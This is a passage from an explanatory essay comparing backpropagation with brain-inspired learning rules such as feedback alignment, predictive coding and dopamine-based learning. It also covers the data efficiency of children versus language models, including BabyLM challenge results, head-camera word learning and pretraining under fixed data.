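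The timing of backpropagation is also hard to reproduce in the brain. A computer runs the network forwards, stores every unit's activity, and then sends errors back in a separate phase. The cortex keeps receiving sights and sounds while it learns, so errors travelling through the same cells would mix with those signals. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* reviews several proposed ways to keep them apart, such as separate error cells, separate compartments within one cell, or weaker connections from higher areas to lower ones.

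The computer also has to calculate the errors for every later layer before it can calculate those for an earlier one. It then changes all the weights together, usually after averaging over a batch of examples. The brain has no obvious way to coordinate its changes like this, and an animal often has to learn from one event at a time.

These objections apply to exact backpropagation, and an approximation might avoid them. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) note that mice, birds, monkeys and people all have brain cells that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected. They argue that if the cortex has error cells, it should make full use of them. They simulated a circuit in which one population of cells carried representations and another carried errors, both running continuously without separate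 phases. With five cells of each kind, the circuit learned to balance a pole on a cart. It also matched backpropagation at imitating other networks of up to five areas. Two rival brain models did worse on the more complex of these tasks.

To save computation, Max and colleagues set the backward weights to noisy copies of the forward ones. They cite earlier work on how a brain could learn such weights, but their simulations assume the brain has already learned them. They also leave open how a cell could signal a negative error, since it can't fire at a negative rate.

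### Random feedback in place of copied weights

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward weights don't have to match the forward weights at all. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error back through random connections that never change. In the two-weight network from the first section, backpropagation multiplies the output error of −1 by $w_2 = 2$, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w_1$ from 0.5 to 0.7. With a fixed feedback weight of 0.7 in place of $w_2$, $w_1$ moves to 0.57, a smaller step in the right direction.

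If the feedback weight were −0.7, $w_1$ would at first move the wrong way, falling until it became negative. The ordinary update for $w_2$ would then make $w_2$ negative too. The product of two negative weights is positive, so the network would still reach its target. The method gets its name from the way the forward weights adapt to the random feedback until that feedback becomes useful.

Feedback alignment works less well in larger networks. *NeuroPlastic* (2026) reports that the method performs worse beyond simple benchmarks and that nobody has shown it to scale to modern architectures. When Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried it on the ImageNet photographs in 2018, it misclassified about 93% of them, compared with 71% for backpropagation in a network of the same design.

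Backward connections can come to match forward ones if both receive the same adjustments and both lose a small fraction of their strength at every step. Suppose a forward connection has strength 2, its backward partner has strength 0.7, and the loss is 1% per step. The shared adjustments don't affect the difference between them, so the loss shrinks it from 1.3 to less than 0.01 in 500 steps. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues trained deep networks on ImageNet with a method of this kind and nearly matched backpropagation. Weight transport is therefore a weaker objection than it once seemed, although nobody has shown that paired connections in the brain behave this way.

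### Settling first and learning afterwards

Predictive coding, a family of models from neuroscience, changes the order of events. Each layer of the network predicts the activity $h_k$ of the next, and the network's "energy" is the sum of the squared prediction errors:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \lVert h_k - f_k(h_{k-1}) \rVert^2$$

Learning from one example takes three steps.

1. Hold the input at the stimulus and the output at the correct answer.
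2. Let the activity in between settle where the energy is lowest.
3. Adjust each weight to reduce the error that remains next to it.

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call this principle prospective configuration, because the cells first take on the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to preserve it. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result.

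The paper's example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Suppose the sight of the river activates one hidden cell through a weight of 1, and that cell predicts the sound and the smell through two more weights of 1. The correct outputs are now 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation lowers the sound weight, but it also lowers the weight from the river to the hidden cell, which both predictions share. With a learning rate of 0.2, the predicted sound falls from 1 to 0.64, and the predicted smell, which was right, falls from 1 to 0.80.

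In predictive coding, the hidden cell first settles at ⅔, the value that minimizes the sum of the three squared errors. At that level the smell prediction is too low, so its weight rises while the other two fall. With a learning rate of 0.5, the sound prediction falls to 0.65, almost the same correction as before, but the smell prediction falls only to 0.93. Settling first exposes the correction's side effect on smell, so the same step can compensate for most of it.

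Song and colleagues tested whether this benefit carries over to larger problems. They compared networks of the same structure under the two rules, using the best learning rate for each. A 15-layer image classifier learned faster with prospective configuration, which also did better with few examples and when weights changed after every example. When training alternated between two sets of five clothing categories, networks using prospective configuration forgot less of one set while learning the other. The advantage also appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and in three simple reinforcement-learning tasks.

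The researchers also simulated earlier experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick to a target against a force that pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. When participants later felt the "blue" force on a red background, they also adjusted their subsequent movements for blue, even though that trial hadn't shown it. A small network with prospective configuration reproduced this because the force reactivated the hidden cell for the blue context. Under backpropagation, that cell stayed inactive and its connections didn't change.

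The fit to human behaviour is suggestive, but Bayesian models had already explained the same data. A network trained with backpropagation might also infer the context if it received the force as an input. The machine learning results are more relevant to the claim that backpropagation is a worse rule than the brain's, because they compare two rules on the same network and data, and the more brain-like rule performs better. But these results come from small problems, and the network must settle before each update, which Song and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

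### What recordings show about dopamine and dendrites

Recordings from living animals give the best evidence for two kinds of teaching signal. The better-known one is dopamine, a chemical that a small group of cells releases widely across the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that these cells in monkeys fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice then fails to come, they pause. Their activity resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error:

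$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the reward the animal expected in its previous situation, $V(s')$ is what it expects now, and $r$ and $\gamma$ are again the reward and the discount factor. In a three-factor learning rule, a synapse that has just been active carries a temporary mark, and $\delta$ determines whether the marked synapses grow stronger or weaker. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine enlarged the contact points of recently active synapses in slices of mouse brain only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activity.

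This rule uses only local information and a broadcast signal, so it avoids every objection to backpropagation, but learning is slow. If ten thousand synapses were active before a reward, all of them grow stronger, including those that made the reward less likely. The helpful ones end up stronger than the rest only after many trials. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, calls this kind of learning inefficient for that reason. Will Dabney and colleagues showed in 2020 that dopamine cells differ somewhat in what they signal, but that is far from giving every cell its own correction.

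Harnett's group looked for individual corrections in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. The underlying idea, described in *Local processors*, is that a neuron receives a teaching signal on its distant upper branches and ordinary input on its lower ones, and that the mismatch serves as a local error. This idea had been hard to test because nobody knows whether a particular neuron should become more or less active for an animal to get better at, say, running.

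In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) chose for themselves which neurons would help a mouse earn a reward and which would hinder it. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in the mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. All six mice learned to control the pattern. Meanwhile, the researchers measured whether each neuron's distant dendrites responded more or less strongly than expected from the activity in its cell body.

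When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendritic response rose in the helpful neurons and fell in the harmful ones, and the reverse happened when it moved away. A broadcast signal should affect both groups in the same way. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on these dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice no longer learned properly.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the cortex gives individual neurons their own corrections, as backpropagation does. The signals were faint, and a decoder using them correctly predicted whether a trial would succeed only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. They also followed the change in the error, not the error itself as in standard backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, or whether they alter synapses or only influence the neuron's activity at that moment. The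 result also fits other proposed learning rules that give each neuron its own correction. Even so, it weakens the argument that the brain has no detailed error signals.

### Learning a place in one visit

Connections in the hippocampus can change much faster. Some of its neurons, called place cells, each fire when an animal is at a particular spot. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues recorded from these cells while mice ran on a treadmill. Occasionally a cell's dendrites produced a strong, long-lasting electrical event called a plateau potential, which strengthened inputs that were active within several seconds before or after it. On the next lap the cell fired at that spot, so a single event had created a place memory. The researchers could also create a place memory at a spot they chose by triggering the event artificially.

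Neither Hebb's rule nor gradient descent works like this. Hebb's rule strengthens inputs that help make a cell fire, which these inputs had not done, and gradient descent makes thousands of small changes instead of one large one. However, the mechanism stores where something happened and doesn't extract a general rule from many experiences.

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain would need both a hippocampus that learns quickly and a cortex that learns slowly. Their theory of complementary learning systems underlies the standard account of these two regions. They argued that the cortex has to learn slowly to find what many events have in common. They demonstrated the problem with fast learning in a network already trained on facts about several birds and fish. When they then trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, it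 learned quickly, but the training damaged what it had learned about the other animals. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin in with the earlier examples, but it retained the earlier facts. The theory proposes that the hippocampus supplies this mixture by replaying stored events to the cortex.

Recordings support the idea that the hippocampus replays experiences. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1994 that place cells in the hippocampus that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) used electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of activity in which replay mostly occurs. The rats treated this way learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same pulses at other times. But the hippocampus also replays routes that an animal has never taken, so replay may serve planning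 as well as memory. It is also much harder to show that a particular replay changed particular connections in the cortex than to show that replay occurs.

The cortex can sometimes learn quickly, too. Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues (2007) trained rats for weeks to find different flavours of food at different places in an arena. The rats could then learn a new pair of flavour and place in one trial, and they still remembered it after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. When the rats already had relevant knowledge, a lasting memory formed outside the hippocampus within days.

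McClelland and colleagues trained their model of the cortex with backpropagation. Their theory requires a second, faster store, the hippocampus, but not a different rule for slow learning. Engineers have copied this arrangement in several ways. People can still learn a great deal when the hippocampus is damaged. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. The three could hardly remember the events of a day, yet they attended mainstream schools and acquired language, literacy and factual knowledge in the low average to average range.

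### How the alternatives compare in large networks

For years, the main weakness of predictive coding was that it could work in a small network but fail in a deep one. A correction at the output spreads backwards one layer at a time while the network settles, and it can become too small for the computer's limited precision before it reaches the early layers. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the standard method performed badly in deeper networks, but a version with several modifications roughly matched backpropagation. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. A thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), still named data sets the size of ImageNet as the main challenge, with language models further off.

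In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Their method nudges the output slightly toward the correct answer, rather than holding it there, and lets the network settle. The best version repeats this with a nudge in the opposite direction and compares the two states. That version is harder to justify biologically, because a synapse would have to remember one state while the network was in the other. A version with only one nudge remained competitive.

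This result is in some tension with the one from Song and colleagues. The update approaches backpropagation as the nudge shrinks, but Song and colleagues found their advantages by letting activity change substantially before the weights did. They criticise small nudges as an unnatural constraint that removes the benefit. On harder image sets, Kerjan and colleagues found that nudging clearly outperformed the main alternative, which moves the outputs directly towards the answer. So the largest success for a brain-inspired rule comes from one that closely approximates backpropagation, and nobody has yet shown the special benefits of prospective configuration at that scale.

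ImageNet is a modest test by current standards. In their survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) find that the largest systems still depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They also point out that graphics chips favor backpropagation because they are good at large blocks of identical multiplications and poor at the scattered local updates that most brain-like learning rules need. Backpropagation's lead therefore partly reflects the hardware, and predictive coding might run much faster on analog chips that physically settle into a stable state, as Song and colleagues hope.

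### Whether the brain's rule is better

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s and spent years looking for something like it in the brain, has suggested that backpropagation may be better than the brain's own learning rule. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections, and that maybe it has "actually got a much better learning algorithm than us". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) quotes the remark with approval in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* and adds that every biologically plausible rule since Hebb's has at best roughly matched backpropagation. The experiments by Song and colleagues are an exception on small problems.

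Hinton's argument is about how much knowledge a system stores per connection, while the claim about human learning is usually about how much a learner gains per experience. These two measures can favor different learning rules. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person has about 500,000 synapses for every token of language they have encountered by adulthood. A leading model that trains on 100 trillion tokens has about 20 tokens for every weight. The model needs a rule that stores a lot in few connections, but a person has many connections and very little data, so a different rule might work best. Hinton's comparison also treats a synapse as equivalent to a weight, which is only a rough guess, and ignores everything the brain does besides storing facts.

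An essay on the website LessWrong argues that biological learning rules evolved for cells that are slow, noisy and unable to communicate over long distances. A computer has none of these problems, so a rule designed to cope with them probably has no advantage there. Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who doubts that imitation can teach continual learning, has debated this with the essay's author. The argument is plausible, but a constraint can also lead to a useful rule. Animals have to learn from one event at a time, and prospective configuration did best relative to backpropagation in that setting.

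More brain recordings may show which rule people learn by, but they could not show that AGI needs the same rule. To show that the brain's rule is better, researchers would have to train two networks with the same architecture, starting weights and data, one using the brain's rule and the other using backpropagation, and find that the first reached a given level of performance after seeing much less of the data. To show that AGI requires the brain's rule, they would also need evidence that backpropagation could not match it with any amount of extra data or computation.

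### What evolution could have supplied

The brain's advantage may also come from its priors, but a more exact count strengthens Patel's argument that the genome is too small to hold trained weights. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each holds two bits because it can be one of four letters. The total is 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, a quarter of Patel's figure. A 5-terabyte model is about 6,700 times as large. A complete list of the brain's connections would be even larger. Identifying one cell among roughly 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing 100 trillion connections would need around 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

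The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck", but in 2019 he drew almost the opposite lesson from it. Spiders hunt and foals walk soon after birth, so animals must inherit useful circuits despite the limit. The genome can't list every connection, but it can hold rules for growing them, and one short rule can wire millions of cells. Zador suggests that the bottleneck even helps, because the genome has room only for general patterns. In 2024 he and his colleagues compressed the weights of trained image classifiers by several orders of magnitude. The networks they rebuilt from the compressed description performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones, before any further training.

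The experiment shows that a small description can hold a lot of skill, at least for simple image tasks. It is weaker evidence about the skills in which people most outperform other animals. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution has not had time to build circuits for reading, let alone programming. Whatever people inherit that helps them read or program must be much more general than a foal's ability to walk.

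Adam Marblestone, another neuroscientist, argued in a podcast interview with Patel that evolution's most important discovery was a set of reward and loss functions, which steer what a brain learns during its lifetime. Newborn babies, for example, turn to follow simple face-like patterns within hours of birth. A preference like that takes little information to specify, but it ensures that the baby spends months looking at faces and can learn more about them through ordinary learning. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval could direct other learning in the same way.

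The LessWrong essay presents curiosity as the best support for this. Reinforcement-learning programs used to fail at video games with rare rewards because they almost never found one. DeepMind's Agent57 received an additional reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and in 2020 it passed the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark. The added reward made the games learnable, but the program still needed tens of billions of frames of play and learned more slowly than a person does. The essay adds that human drives evolved over hundreds of millions of years of selection. Curiosity may be easy to imitate, but engineers might need a lot of computation to rediscover the social drives. Byrnes has written at length about innate rewards, but according to the essay, he attributes most of the human advantage to a way of planning, using a learned model of the world, that nobody has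 yet reproduced.

If Marblestone's proposal is right, the problem lies in the objective rather than the learning rule. A network could then keep using backpropagation and still learn much more like a person, provided that engineers found out what to reward.

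## Models trained on as little data as a child receives

Researchers can test the claim about data directly by giving a network no more language than a child gets and seeing what it learns. To set that limit, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, start from an estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. Over twelve years that comes to 24 to 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million.

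A leading language model is trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Thirty trillion tokens make about 22 trillion words, or more than 200,000 for each word the child hears. The ratio was much smaller for Chinchilla, a 2022 model. BabyLM, a yearly competition in training models on little text, puts Chinchilla's training data at 1.4 trillion words, or over 10,000 for each word that a 13-year-old has heard. The ratio grew because developers kept adding text as it kept helping, not because models became worse learners. It therefore reflects how much data developers chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs for any one skill.

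The ratio of a model's training data to a child's also depends on which children are counted. The amount of speech that adults address to children varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups, and children learn to talk in all of them.

### What a child sees

Words are only a small part of what reaches a child's brain. In 2024 Yann LeCun argued that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data as the largest language models, nearly all of it through the eyes. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. LeCun assumed each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, or 20 megabytes a second in total. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, so the total is roughly 1,150 terabytes. He compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text at 2 bytes each, which is 20 terabytes.

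Measurements of the retina suggest a lower figure. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and scaled the result up to the human eye, which gave about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, a second. At that rate, two eyes would deliver about 144 terabytes in four years, an eighth of LeCun's total. LeCun has since used a similar number, with 1 byte a second for each fibre. Text collections have also grown, and 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each come to 90 terabytes. By these figures, a four-year-old and a large language model have received about the same amount of data.

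However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At Koch's rate, one eye watching an empty street for an hour would send 4.5 gigabytes, several times the data in all the words the child hears by the age of 12. Most of it would repeat what the eye sent a moment before. LeCun answers that a learner needs this kind of repetition, because it can only practise predicting one part of a scene from another if the parts are related.

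People who lack one of these streams provide a better test. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed children blind from birth and found that they learned to talk much as sighted children do. One blind three-year-old had worked out a sensible meaning for "look", even though it describes a sense she did not have. When someone told her to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards.

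In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to sort and rank animals by appearance. The two groups agreed substantially on size, shape and texture, and disagreed most about colour. Sighted people find colour easiest to put into words, so the blind participants can't simply have memorised descriptions. The researchers concluded that the blind participants inferred much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is.

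Deaf children of signing parents acquire sign language on about the usual schedule, but deaf children who have no usable language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with any language they learn later. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later earned a university degree.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that models need more words than children because they can't see. But it doesn't show that a mind could develop from words alone, since blind and deaf people still touch things, move around and learn what their actions do.

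### Rules and early winners of the BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM competition has run every year since 2023. Entrants in its Strict track may train a model on at most 100 million words. The limit in the Strict-Small track is 10 million, which is how many words a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supply a collection of text for training. In the first version, 56% of the text was speech, mostly film subtitles, and about 40% of the text was meant for children or suitable for them. Other tracks have allowed pictures, music or feedback from a larger model.

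The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. A second group of tests, drawn from the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections, covers tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants fine-tune their models for each task.

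In 2023, 31 teams submitted 162 models. ELC-BERT, built by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both tracks. It scored 0.74 overall in the Strict track, against 0.71 for Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights that had trained on 2 trillion tokens. In 2024 the same pair won both tracks again with GPT-BERT. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Extra grammar and dialogue tests | GLUE tasks |
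|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 75 | 84 |
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 100 million words | 85 | 77 | 78 |
| ELC-BERT (2023) | 10 million words | 80 | 67 | 74 |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 100 million words | 86.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 10 million words | 81.2 | 69.4 | 76.5 |

Individual people score about 89% on BLiMP, and the best entry came within 2.5 points of that score. A majority vote among people scores 96%, which may be the fairer target.

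ELC-BERT's overall win over Llama 2 is weaker than it looks, because the lead came from one test, of how models generalise. The two were almost level on grammar, and Llama 2 did better on the GLUE tasks without being fine-tuned for them. In one task from the generalisation test, training sentences labelled 1 all contain both an adjective and the word "the", and those labelled 0 contain neither. The organisers then show the model "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the", to see whether it learned the grammatical rule (adjectives) or the superficial one (the word "the"). On a scale from −1, for always choosing the superficial rule, to 1, for always choosing the grammatical one, ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26.

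ELC-BERT was also trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times over, for a total of about 45 billion words. Warstadt and colleagues point out that this is about as much as BERT, a Google model from 2018, processed in its training. ELC-BERT still made impressive use of 100 million words of text, but a child doesn't hear twelve years of conversation repeated hundreds of times.

### Which changes helped

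The gains came mainly from the architecture and the training objective. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT-BERT combines the objectives of GPT-style models, which predict the next word, and BERT-style models, which fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. Charpentier and Samuel shifted the second kind of prediction by one position so that one network could do both. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a ratio of about one part next-word prediction to seven parts filling in hidden words tended to work well. Using the context on both sides probably helps a model learn more from each sentence, but it differs from how people listen, since they hear words in order.

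Many more teams tried to imitate childhood directly. In 2023, 13 of the 31 used a curriculum, in which the model trains on easy material first. They sorted sentences by length, word rarity or grammatical complexity, and some enlarged the vocabulary step by step. Most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement. One team tested a range of curricula against careful controls and found few gains. A child's early limits may still work as a curriculum, as Dupoux and colleagues suggest, but sorting text doesn't reproduce those limits.

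The 2025 round limited entrants to ten passes through the data, partly because the organisers considered hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that no entry in the Strict track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which they had retrained under the new limit. GPT-BERT averaged up to 63.0 on the language tests, while the best new entry, a diffusion model that learns by restoring hidden words, reached 58.4. In Strict-Small, a model trained mostly on the words it predicted least accurately reached 58.3, one point above the best baseline.

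That round also scored how closely models resemble people. The tests included whether the words a model rates as unlikely are the ones that slow human readers down, and whether models learn words in the same order as children. A different entry won this part of the Strict track with 20.4 points, but several versions of GPT-BERT scored higher here too.

Adding pictures has helped little. In 2024 three teams submitted eight models trained on text and images, and none beat the organisers' own baselines. The only such entry in 2025 scored 49.0 on the language tests, against 55.8 for the best baseline, and the organisers then dropped the image-and-text track. The track's design may partly explain these results, because the organisers supplied images in a ready-made numerical form that entrants could not improve. A workshop paper by Ganescu and colleagues did beat the baselines by having the model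 adjust how much it used the picture for each word. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for a child's experience of being handed a cup while someone names it.

Feedback from a larger model has not yet helped either. The best interactive entry of 2025, which completed stories and had them graded by a version of Llama, averaged 54.4. A plain GPT-2 model trained only on text averaged 55.4.

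### Facts and in-context learning

The same models do much worse outside grammar. The 2024 round introduced a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world. In one kind of question, Ali is facing a piano and turns left, and the model must judge which side of him the piano is now on. A 12-year-old, with years of experience moving around rooms, finds such questions easy. Guessing gives 50%, and most entries scored close to that. GPT-BERT had the highest score, at 58.4%. Some teams had first reported 60 to 70%, but the scoring software had been counting ties as correct. The organisers suggest that the training text may not contain the knowledge the test requires, or that current architectures learn grammar more readily than facts about objects.

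The absence of in-context learning in models trained on so little data matters more for AGI, because that ability is the best answer to the objection that language models stop learning on release. The organisers tried three times to replace fine-tuning with instructions or examples in the input, and their models performed at or near chance. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In-context learning depends heavily on induction heads, which formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A model trained on 100 million words ten times processes about 1.3 billion tokens.

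### The 2026 round

The fourth BabyLM round keeps the two English tracks and adds a multilingual one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 100 million words across English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants in the English tracks may also use pictures or a teacher model, as long as the teacher's text counts towards the word limit. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in early May was 80.75%, from the Strict track. This is below GPT-BERT's 2024 score, but the leaderboard is only a provisional guide, because direct submissions were not due until mid-July and the workshop was planned for late October 2026.

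*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that ranked first in the multilingual track at the time of submission. It averaged 52.4 on all the tests, against 45.9 for the official baseline. On the tests that were public beforehand, it gained about 11 points, about 9 of them from preparing the data. About 6 of those 9 came from joining short fragments into longer passages, and most of the rest came from using another language model to cut filler from English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese.

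That second step complicates the comparison with a child. The model that did the rewriting was trained on trillions of tokens, and some of what it learned goes into the cleaned-up text. GPT-BERT has a similar problem, because a third of its 2024 training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories generated by a large model. Entries like these show how well a network can learn from 100 million well-chosen words, but a child learns from twelve years of talk that nobody has condensed in advance.

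### Whether these models learn grammar as infants do

The grammar scores particularly interest linguists because they bear on Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the rules of their language from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints specific to language. If a network without such constraints learned grammar from as many words as a child hears, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

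Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, compared nine studies of this kind and concluded that no such network exists yet. The models do well on common constructions but much worse on the rarer ones at the centre of Chomsky's argument. For example, to turn "The boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, a speaker must move "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, rather than "is", the first auxiliary in the sentence. Children rarely hear examples that distinguish this rule from one that moves the first auxiliary. GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words scored barely above chance on such questions, and more data within that range did not help. On a wider set of these rarer constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%.

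Models also did most of their learning from the first 10 million words. Training on 100 million words instead of 10 million raised GPT-BERT's BLiMP score only from 81% to 86%. The kind of text mattered little. When trained on 4.3 million words, GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score from conversations with children as from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues reason that if these models learned as infants do, more realistic input should make a difference. They infer that infants either have different biases or use something the models can't detect, such as who is speaking.

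Their first conclusion is sound, and they add that the results don't prove Chomsky right either. The second is less certain. Both kinds of text may simply contain enough evidence for the common constructions that BLiMP tests. The hardest tests also used plain GPT-2 or older networks, not GPT-BERT, which scores about 11 points higher than GPT-2 on BLiMP when trained on 100 million words. A stronger model might learn the rare constructions too, but that would need testing.

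Twelve years of children's input may be too much to allow a model. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much like adults by the age of five, after about 50 million words. At the yearly rates Warstadt and colleagues give, a child would receive only 10 to 35 million words by that age, and so would have reached that level with even less input.

### Learning from one child's camera

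A more faithful experiment trains a network on what a particular child saw and heard. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University did this with recordings from a head-mounted camera that an Australian boy wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video with transcribed speech covered about 1% of his waking life and contained some 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances.

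The network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training moved the two lists closer together if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and further apart if they didn't. The list for the word "ball" eventually ended up close to the lists for frames that showed balls. Nobody labeled any objects, and the network had no built-in assumptions about how words work, such as a rule that a new word probably names a whole object.

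To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the boy's video, one of which showed what the word named. It chose correctly 62% of the time across 22 concepts, compared with 25% for random guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67% on the same test. The child-trained network scored 35% when tested with photographs of unfamiliar objects on a white background.

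So a general learning method can pick up the meanings of some common nouns from a small sample of one child's life. This weakens the view that word learning requires special inborn mechanisms. But 22 nouns is a small vocabulary. By the age at which the recordings end, a typical child says a few hundred words and has begun to combine them. The researchers also supplied written transcripts, so the network never had to find words in a stream of sound.

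In 2025 Vong and Brenden Lake extended the method to all three children in the same collection of recordings, using automatic transcripts and several kinds of network, and found that the networks again learned word meanings. Bria Long and colleagues have assembled BabyView, a larger and sharper set of head-camera video, which had 493 hours at its first release in 2024. The standard vision and language models they trained on it improved with more hours of video but still performed worse than the same kinds of model trained on curated data, and the gap was largest in vision. Photographs on the internet usually show one well-lit object in the middle of the frame, whereas a toddler's camera mostly records floors, elbows and parts of furniture.

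Nobody knows how much these models would improve with more video, and Emin Orhan's two estimates differ widely. In 2021 he trained vision models on growing amounts of everyday video and extrapolated that they would need between a million and a billion years of it to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2023 he used a different method, increasing the model's size and the image resolution along with the amount of video. The estimate fell to 20,000 hours, about as long as a child has been awake by the age of five. This figure is also an extrapolation, from experiments with at most 5,000 hours. Still, since changing the model reduced the estimate so much, the gap between models and people probably has more to do with the particular model than with neural networks in general.

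### Stretching a fixed amount of text with computation

A child receives little language data, but the child's brain may perform a lot of computation. Gul and colleagues don't limit how much computation BabyLM entrants use, partly because some estimates suggest that entrants are unlikely to use more than a child's brain does. This makes it reasonable to ask how much better a model trained on the same text could become with unlimited computation.

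Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this with 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood. The usual recipe soon failed. With too many passes or too many weights, the models began to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. The remedy was a much stronger weight decay, up to 30 times the standard setting. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew:

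$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

$N$ is again the number of weights in billions. The formula gives a loss of about 3.60 for 0.3 billion weights, 3.47 for 1.4 billion and 3.43 for an infinitely large model, so increasing size alone can lower the loss very little further. This agrees with the small saving from size that Xu and colleagues' law implies.

Kim and colleagues did better by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. A group of three models, each with 0.3 billion weights, beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model, and the estimated limit for a very large group was 3.27. One explanation is that a single network tends to rely on one of several cues that would each give the right answer. Networks that start from different random weights rely on different cues, so the group can use them all.

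The researchers estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss as all their methods combined. This figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size, but much of the benefit is achievable in practice. One small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage. In a separate test on mathematical text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed standard training on 73 billion, a data saving of about 17.5 times, though those models had already completed ordinary pretraining.

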